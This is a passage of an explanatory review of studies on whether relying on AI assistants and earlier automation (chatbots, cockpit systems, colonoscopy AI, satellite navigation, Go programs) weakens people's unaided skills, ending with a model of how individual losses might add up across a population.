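Suppose two groups can each solve 60% of a certain kind of problem without AI. One group practises for an hour and improves to 75%. The other spends the hour asking a chatbot for answers and improves to 65%. When both are tested without AI, the second group scores ten points lower than the first, although it has improved too.

In an experiment with logic puzzles, people who could buy AI help improved less at working alone than people who couldn't. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in the order that satisfied a set of rules. The graduates worked alone at the beginning and end. In between, some could pay a small part of their bonus to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. All groups started at about two correctly placed objects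 a minute. By the end, people without AI had gained 1.95 objects a minute, those offered expensive help 1.66, and those offered cheap help 1.32.

The groups were equally accurate on the final test, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had had no help took 92. The cheap-help group had also become faster, but by less than the no-help group, so the final test alone could wrongly suggest that AI had made people slower. It is uncertain whether the cheap-help group really improved less, because the difference between the two groups passes only a lenient statistical test.

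*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes adding a group that spends the same time on something unrelated. The case for harm would be stronger if people who used AI did worse than this group, which had no practice. To show that anyone had declined, researchers would also need comparable tests before and after. Liu and colleagues had no such group, and their tests were not comparable. All three opening problems took one step, while two of the three final problems took more, so a person whose skill had not changed would probably have done worse on the final ones. The control group's scores stayed level, presumably because practising on 11 problems made up for the extra difficulty. The fall of 11 percentage points among people who asked for answers could therefore be due entirely to missing this practice.

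One of the final problems was also the same as a practice problem. People in the control group had already worked through it or seen the solution after getting it wrong. Someone who had copied the assistant's answer had less reason to remember how to solve it.

### Pupils, programmers and students

Missed practice is an even more likely explanation when people are learning something new. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, and the students practised on set problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. The exam counted towards their grades, and every exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

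Some classes practised with textbooks and notes. Others used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. A third group used a tutor version of the same chatbot, which had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The textbook classes averaged 28 out of 100 during practice. The plain chatbot raised scores by 14 points and the tutor version by 36.

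The textbook classes averaged 32 points on the exam. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 5.4 points lower, which Bastani and colleagues describe as a 17% loss relative to the textbook average. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, similar to that in the second fractions experiment. Students who had used the tutor version scored 0.4 points lower than the textbook classes, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

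Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse mainly because they used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes do not seem to explain the loss. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but when its reasoning on a practice problem was unreliable, students did not do noticeably worse on the matching exam problem. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but copying from it would also be more rewarding. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others.

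*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers as they first learned to use Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, understanding what pieces of code do, and finding errors.

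The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available points. Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although all of its members completed both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

Nobody in this experiment had the skill at the start, so the AI group failed to acquire it rather than losing it. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise errors. This matters for oversight because someone who checks AI-written code has to find the errors in it.

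Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four people who let it write everything finished in under 20 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. These groups are too small to give reliable averages, and again people chose their own approach.

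All these tests came within minutes of the AI help. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days before testing. He gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a short presentation about AI, either with ChatGPT or without any AI tools. He then invited them back for a surprise test, on which those who had prepared with ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%.

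The students with ChatGPT studied for 3.2 hours on average, and the others for 5.8. Adjusting for study time shrinks the gap from 11 points to 6.5, so ChatGPT may have done harm partly because students who used it stopped studying sooner. But the adjustment is not very reliable, because students estimated their own study time and the published test statistic for the difference in hours (4.92) does not match the published averages and spreads, which imply about 11.

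Barcaui's results don't support the further claim that the ChatGPT group forgot faster. Nobody tested the students just after they had studied, and Barcaui assumed in the forgetting curves that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the other group had avoided AI.

### Experiments in which AI did no harm

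*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest. A week later it was still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and it also wrote better essays without help. The benefit is about as large as the loss among the Turkish students.

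Several differences could explain the opposite results. Both groups of undergraduates had the same amount of time and on average used equal amounts of it, so AI did not shorten their study, whereas in Brazil it apparently did. Undergraduates with AI spent the time they saved on writing reading and searching instead. Both groups were paid according to how well they did, and more than half of those with access to AI asked it to explain concepts. The subject matter may also have helped. A chatbot's explanation of gene editing contains the facts needed for a test, but a worked answer to a fraction problem helps in a test only if the student has understood the method.

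The advantage faded among students who had AI write their essays. They made up only 9% of those who used AI, whereas most people in the fractions experiment had asked mainly for answers. If more of the undergraduates had let AI write their essays, the average benefit might have been smaller or disappeared.

Other experiments also found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people analysed a work problem with AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Earlier AI use did not lower their scores, and it slightly raised the scores of less-educated people. But people could do well by remembering the AI's analysis, without getting better at analysing problems. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make a series of decisions and left them neither better nor worse at making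 them afterwards.

Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps senior lawyers can compare the AI's draft with what they would have written and learn from the difference.

Across these studies, people who kept thinking for themselves did better once the AI was gone. Wu and colleagues found larger gains among people who spent more of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar link in two problem-solving studies, but notes that the design could not show whether taking part in the reasoning caused the better performance. The best randomised evidence is the Turkish comparison between the plain chatbot and the tutor version. However, the tutor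 version both withheld answers and made fewer mistakes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

### Evidence over months

Trattner also summarises a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary-school students in China. After students began to use AI, their homework marks rose and their marks in closed-book exams fell. Their entrance exam results worsened in the longer run. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had started with those who had not. The comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which would not be true if, for example, many students turned to AI because they had begun to fall behind.

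*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a similar period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It uses records of millions of interactions on a commercial platform for learning mathematics. The study compared problems students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It found that AI reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. As in Brazil, students seem to have learned less partly because they studied less. The result fits the Chinese data, although neither study assigned AI use at random.

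In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (also described by Trattner), people talked with an AI that helped them judge whether claims were true. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the decline may have been caused by boredom or by harder claims in later weeks.

Two other studies often come up in this debate, but they provide less evidence about unaided performance. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (an EEG). According to a summary in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), people who wrote with a chatbot showed weaker connections between the signals from different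 parts of the brain, and afterwards they were worse at recalling quotations. The EEG recordings were made while a chatbot was doing part of the work, so they are not evidence of lasting damage. Only 18 people returned for a session in which they switched methods, too few to show how they would write without the chatbot.

Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, points out that participants rated their own critical thinking, that Gerlich surveyed them only once, and that the article has been corrected. A survey like this can't show whether AI weakens critical thinking or whether people who dislike thinking hard use more AI.

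Early results about technology and memory also call for caution. A well-known set of experiments from 2011 suggested that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce some of the results.

### Missed practice, low motivation, a jolt or lost ability

Missed practice fits most of the evidence. It explains why programmers who encountered fewer errors were worst at finding them, and why the Turkish students did worse on exam problems that closely matched the ones they had given to a chatbot. It also explains why the tutor version, which made students do more of the work, caused no measurable loss. It is less convincing for the reading experiment, because adults have read for most of their lives and five questions are not much practice. Still, the questions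 all followed a similar pattern, so people who had worked out a few would have known what to look for.

Lower motivation probably contributes to the results of Liu and colleagues. In each of their experiments, about half of the gap between the groups comes from additional skipped questions and the rest from additional wrong answers. In the reading test, for example, the AI group's share of correct answers was 13 percentage points lower, with seven points due to skips and six to wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that working alone feels slower and more tiring after instant answers. But skipping can also reflect ability, although they treat it as a measure of persistence alone. Someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions may skip a problem for that reason.

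People paid a flat fee also have little reason to persist. But the Turkish exam counted towards students' grades, and the loss there was about as large, relative to the spread of scores, as in the second fractions experiment. So low stakes can't explain all of the results.

Losing a tool suddenly could also unsettle people for a few minutes. A driver whose satnav fails halfway through a trip may do worse than one who set out with a map, even if both are equally good at reading maps. The second fractions experiment partly allowed for this by also taking away the control group's sidebar of three worked examples, but losing that is very different from losing an assistant that can answer every problem. A longer final test would help, since the disruption should wear off after a few problems while a missing skill should not. The Brazilian students took their test 45 days after they had stopped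 using ChatGPT for the task, so the disruption of losing it can't explain their lower scores.

Loss of ability is the least likely explanation for the results of the short experiments. Adults who learned fractions at school probably couldn't unlearn them in 15 minutes. If AI had weakened their reasoning in general, they should also have done worse at tasks they had never used it for. Researchers could have tested this by giving people AI help with fractions and then having them answer reading questions alone, but each of these experiments ended with a test of the same kind of work the AI had helped with. Researchers would need to study people who were already good at something and then used AI for months to detect the loss of an established skill. A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies comes closer to this, though it was not an experiment.

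The difference matters because a student who has missed practice can catch up by practising, and low motivation may recover when there is a good reason to try. Both are still harmful if they become habits, since a student who asks a chatbot for every answer will miss practice every day and may never build the skills that later subjects require.

### General ability after years of use

None of these studies measured general cognitive ability, which requires a varied set of mental tests. The experiments tested people on fractions, school mathematics, a code library and facts about AI. The two longest studies, in China and on the mathematics platform, measured how well students had learned particular subjects. Jolakoski and colleagues, who built a mathematical model of how AI might erode fluid and crystallized ability, call irreversible decline an untested hypothesis.

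The short-term losses can't be added up over years. Someone who loses a fifth of a standard deviation on fractions after one session will not lose 20 standard deviations after a hundred. The effect may fade by the next morning, and in the Dickens–Flynn model a passing influence has almost no lasting effect. Or daily use could turn a brief reluctance to think into a habit, which would be a lasting change in a person's surroundings. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after the help ended, so we can't tell from their results which of these happens.

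A randomised trial lasting several years would be very hard to run because the control group would have to avoid AI throughout. Shen and Tamkin had trouble getting programmers to do this for even an hour. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after an explicit warning.

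## What has long use of automation and other tools done to human skill?

Most experiments with chatbots have lasted minutes or weeks, but pilots, plant operators and doctors have worked with automated systems for months or years. Some of them appear to have lost skills. Other tools have done little harm, and professional Go players got better after computers overtook them.

### Bainbridge's irony

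Engineers automated chemical plants and power stations partly because they thought human operators were unreliable. They left people to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people can't watch such a system well and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the temperature swings above and below the target. Operators who have only watched the process for years may overshoot like beginners, and then they can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy control. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over when something has already gone wrong.

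Mental skills suffer too. People find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and Bainbridge argued that operators develop their knowledge of a plant only by applying it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't.

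After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice.

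Bainbridge's paper argued from earlier research and did not measure how much skill operators lose. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. They cite evidence that programmers who let an agent write their code become so distant from it that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems.

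### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automatic systems. Research from 1971 had suggested which skills would fade. Pilots who had stopped flying for four months could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, working out their position and recognising abnormal situations.

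Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether the same was true of pilots who flew regularly but let automation do most of the flying. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and switched off different systems. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot which way to move them, and the flight management computer keeps track of the route. All 16 pilots had trained to fly without these systems, but only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating with the older system of radio beacons.

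The pilots mostly retained their skill at handling the aircraft. While approaching the airport area with the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed by more than 300 feet from five of 48 assigned altitudes (10%), compared with one (2%) when the autopilot was flying. This difference could be due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble when they had to think for themselves about where the aircraft was and what to do next. Navigating without the flight management computer, they missed 16% of their assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Errors that large suggest the pilots had lost track of what they were supposed to do, because imprecise hand-flying would produce much smaller ones. Casner and colleagues also found problems when pilots had to notice a failed instrument without an automatic warning. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's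 head is "flat-out intellectual work".

Pilots' minds also wandered more when they had less to do. When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, they reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% with both the autopilot and flight director off. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the mental tasks without it. Active supervision may therefore preserve some skill, although pilots with weaker skills might be more inclined to daydream.

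The study can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined, because they hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers. It also had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by radio beacon.

A comparison between airline fleets gives stronger evidence that practice matters. Short-haul pilots land 16 or 17 times a month, while long-haul pilots land two or three times. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) measured how closely pilots from both fleets followed the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, and found that long-haul pilots followed them less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total flying experience did. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues found a similar link between very recent flying and manual control.

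These results may be compatible with the finding that handling skills hold up, because the studies used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations. A long-haul pilot may fly less precisely than before and still fly safely. Pilots may not notice this loss of precision. In a 2008 simulator study by Gillen, pilots flew below the standard required for certification and rated their manual flying more highly than their performance justified.

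### Polish doctors and colonoscopy

A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

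*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
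|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17 examinations. Some articles give the second rate as 22.1%, a figure that was circulating before the full paper appeared. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review from February 2025, repeats it.

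The comparison was observational, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI or not, or patients to the earlier or later period. The four centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, but this applied only after the tool had arrived. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) blurs this distinction by saying that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to evaluate their quality before and after exposure to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, correctly describes the comparison as non-randomised. It found no other study with direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unaided performance.

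The distinction matters because the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 after. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors performed as well as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

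The results with AI add to these doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same tool raised detection by about 20%. If patients and doctors had stayed the same, detection with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier. A change in the patients would explain why both rates were low. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less careful in all their examinations, or the tool may have helped less than it did in the trial.

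The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's decline was small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start declined most, as we would expect if some of them had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

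If the decline was real, lack of practice is still an unlikely cause, because the doctors continued to do almost half of their examinations without AI and had been doctors for 28 years on average. Reduced attention is a more plausible cause. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for a marker may keep waiting for one when working without AI. That habit would harm patients, but a doctor could probably unlearn it faster than a pilot could relearn navigation.

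Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This could happen, but the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply published alongside the letters, three of the study's researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

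### Norway and Japan found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, a measure that, unlike counting adenomas, doesn't require a laboratory test.

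| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse afterwards than before. The experienced doctors may have become slightly worse, but the margin of error rules out a decline as large as the one in Poland, at least for growths of this size.

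Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. But AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians even while they had it. Perhaps they took little notice of the markers and so never came to depend on them. The less experienced doctors' results are also hard to interpret. These doctors were still learning, and on average about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

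A Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), fits the idea of a temporary effect less well. A hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors alternated between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors did. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), which gives the number of doctors as 53, those who had found many adenomas before AI arrived kept improving without it, and those who had found few stayed about the same. This study also had no group of doctors who never used AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors it followed would have improved more if AI had not been introduced.

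Together, the three studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely. They provide less evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no direct evidence of medical trainees failing to acquire a skill because of AI.

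Failing to learn a skill isn't always harmful, but it can matter when something goes wrong. Tsim and colleagues mention surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became common, never learned to operate without it, and supposedly don't need to. But surgeons sometimes have to switch to an open operation partway through a keyhole one, so these surgeons would be in the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators, who need the old skill only in an emergency.

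### Calculators and satellite navigation

Studies of calculators in schools have mostly found no harm to children's arithmetic, though many parents and teachers feared calculators would ruin it. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally did at least as well as other pupils at pencil-and-paper arithmetic. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies and found no harm to pupils' mathematical skills, even in tests taken without calculators. The benefits were clearer when the tests allowed calculators.

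The pupils in these studies used calculators in addition to their arithmetic lessons, so they still learned what multiplication means and practised it by hand. The studies can't show what happens to adults who rely on a calculator for 20 years after leaving school. The fall in arithmetic scores among Norwegian conscripts may be a sign of what happens, if digital tools caused it.

Satellite navigation is different because most drivers who use it never practise finding their way without it. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives were worse at remembering and finding their way without it. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used satellite navigation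 most since the first tests had declined most.

People who already have a poor sense of direction might use satellite navigation more, which would produce the same link. Dahmani and Bohbot found no sign of this when they asked the drivers about their sense of direction, and the decline over three years also suggests that satellite navigation is the cause. But that decline was measured in only 13 people, who chose for themselves how much to use satellite navigation.

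Even if satellite navigation does cause the loss, the loss is narrow. It also does most people little harm, since they rarely need to find their way without a phone.

### Go players who learned from a machine

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Players soon had access to similar programs, which could show them the best move in any position. If superior machines always made people stop thinking, professional play should have become worse.

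In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman Go programs appeared. The researchers analysed more than 5.8 million moves made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

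Professionals play tournaments without a program's help, so these results measure unaided play. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the program's favourite openings, which would help less in an unfamiliar position. There was also no comparison group of professionals without access to programs, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have improved play so suddenly after decades of professional competition.

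Go players have unusually good reasons to learn from a machine. They can't use the program during a match, so they lose games and income if they don't understand why a move works. Office workers who ask a chatbot for a report can usually ask it for the next one too, so they have less reason to learn from it.

### Technology and ageing

The largest collection of long-term evidence concerns older adults. Jared Benge and Michael Scullin's *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 411,000 people, with an average age of about 69 at the start. Those who used digital technology, such as computers, smartphones and the internet, had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. In studies that followed people over time, users also had a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline.

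This is evidence against the idea that digital technology generally damages the mind, but it doesn't show that technology protects it. People whose memory is starting to fail often find a computer confusing and give it up, so low technology use may be a result of decline instead of its cause. Following healthy people for several years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because dementia can develop for a decade or more before diagnosis. Users also tend to be richer, healthier and better educated. The link remained after researchers allowed for such differences, but they can't measure all of them.

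Even if the benefit is real, it might not extend to AI assistants. Someone who learns to use email at 70 has to master something new and may stay in touch with more people. Under the Dickens–Flynn model, both make a person's surroundings more demanding. Having a chatbot write a letter could make them less demanding. These older people also developed their abilities long before they owned a computer, so we can learn little from their results about children who grow up with AI.

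### Why the outcomes differ

The table compares the cases in which researchers measured a particular skill.

| Tool | Do people still practise without it? | What do they do with its output? | Unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit automation | Rarely, especially navigation | Monitor it, with wandering attention | Handling mostly adequate but less precise; navigation weak |
| AI in colonoscopy | Yes, in Poland and Japan | Check each marked spot | Lower in Poland, for uncertain reasons; no decline in Norway or Japan |
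| Calculators in school | Yes, in lessons | Use it within a longer problem | Little or no harm, except perhaps around age nine or ten |
| Satellite navigation | Rarely | Follow it | Probably worse at finding the way |
| Go programs | Yes, in every match | Study it and compare it with their own ideas | Better |

The clearest difference between the tools that harmed skill and those that didn't is whether people kept practicing. Practice also explains why short-haul pilots flew more precisely than long-haul pilots, who practice less. How much practice people need depends on the skill. Pilots can still handle an aircraft reasonably well after long gaps, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of a changing situation fades sooner. Overseeing AI depends mostly on mental skills like these, so occasional practice may not be enough.

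What people do with the tool's output seems to matter as well. A Go player who disagrees with the program tries to find out why and learns from each disagreement, while a driver who follows spoken instructions learns almost nothing about the town. This fits the experiments with chatbots, in which people who asked for explanations tended to do better afterwards than people who asked for answers. But the cases also differ in motivation, age and how researchers measured skill, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from studying the output.

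None of the losses clearly spread beyond the task that people had handed over, but the researchers who tested pilots, doctors and drivers did not look for a wider decline. These results also may not apply to AI assistants, because satellite navigation took over one skill, whereas the same chatbot can write, calculate, plan and check an argument. A person who uses it for everything could lose practice at many skills at once, and there is no close precedent for that among earlier tools.

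## Could losses in individuals add up to a decline across a population?

Individual losses would lower a population's average ability if they lasted, affected many people, and outweighed what other people gained from AI. Feedback could then make the decline larger. Nobody has yet measured a lasting loss of general ability from AI assistance, so researchers can only calculate what would happen under certain assumptions, and their results depend heavily on those assumptions.

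### Would the feedback still work?

In the Dickens–Flynn model, AI assistance would trigger a loss of cognitive ability if it made people's surroundings permanently less demanding. Whether the loss then grew would depend on how ability and surroundings affect each other once AI is widely used.

A pupil who lets a chatbot do the algebra may find the next mathematics course harder, choose an easier one, and so get even less practice. But this feedback depends partly on other people noticing the loss. If the pupil hands in flawless AI-written homework, the teacher has no reason to suggest an easier course. An adult with weak skills might likewise get a demanding job because AI wrote the application, and keep it because AI does much of the work. Ability would then have less effect on people's surroundings. If AI halved the feedback of 0.455 estimated from Dutch twins, the long-run multiplier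 on an initial loss would fall from 1.83 to 1.29.

That would limit how much a new loss could grow, but it could also be a loss in itself. A demanding course helps only pupils who do the hard work themselves. If AI does that work, people gain less from good schools and difficult jobs than earlier generations did.

The social feedback, in which people rise to the expectations of those around them, could also work in reverse. In an office where nobody drafts an argument alone, a new employee has no example to follow, and managers may stop expecting unaided analysis. Schools might stop setting essays because they can't tell who wrote them. But employers might raise their standards because AI is available. Standards for AI-assisted work wouldn't fall just because colleagues had become worse at working alone, so the social feedback might weaken too.

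AI could even trigger a rise in a population's cognitive ability. It can teach, as in the experiment where American undergraduates who had studied with AI still scored higher a week later. It could also make work more demanding by taking over the routine parts. Flynn and Dickens suggest that jobs requiring more initiative helped to raise IQs after 1950. AI might have a similar effect if it left decisions to people, but the opposite effect if people only approved the decisions it made.

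### A hypothetical loss of 1.5 points

Suppose that AI assistance directly and permanently lowers average IQ by 1.5 points. This figure is invented. For scale, an extra year of basic education raises IQ by about two points, so the loss would be like missing nine months of school. (The comparison is rough, because the estimate for education already includes some feedback.)

| Assumed feedback | Multiplier | Total loss, in IQ points |
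|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 |
| Individual, at half the Dutch estimate | 1.29 | 1.9 |
| Individual, at the Dutch estimate of 0.455, after about seven years | 1.77 | 2.7 |
| The same, plus a social feedback of 0.2, in the long run | 2.90 | 4.3 |

The last row comes from the multiplier formula, 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.455 − 0.2) = 4.3. The 1.5 points and the social feedback of 0.2 are both invented. Even without social feedback, the margin of error on the Dutch estimate would allow a long-run loss of two to five points. If 0.455 is replaced with 0.385, the feedback for a child without a twin, the long-run loss would be 2.4 points without social feedback and 3.6 with it.

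The 1.5 points are an average across the whole population. If AI affected only half of the population, those people would have to lose three points each. If AI also raised the other half by one point, the first half would have to lose four points each.

### Why a 15-minute effect is not a trigger

It would be wrong to calculate the decline by multiplying the direct loss from an experiment by 1.77. For example, the gap of 0.20 standard deviations in the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues is equivalent to three IQ points, and multiplying it would give a decline of more than five points.

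A short session with a chatbot is only a passing influence. With a feedback of 0.455, a passing loss of three points would shrink to 1.4 points in the next period, then to 0.6 and 0.3.

The three points also describe performance on a few fraction problems, not IQ. If fractions were one of ten equally weighted parts of an IQ test and the other parts were unaffected, overall IQ would fall by about half a point at most. And the gap may reflect missed practice rather than a decline.

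The assumption that the effects of people's surroundings fade is less certain than the equations imply. Dickens and the psychologist Eric Turkheimer tested it on older twins by checking whether gaps between identical twins at one test had faded by later ones. They found that at least 80% of the variation due to surroundings was permanent, and nearly all the rest was measurement error. But in Danish children aged 5 to 18, they found that differences between identical twins at one test hardly predicted differences several years later.

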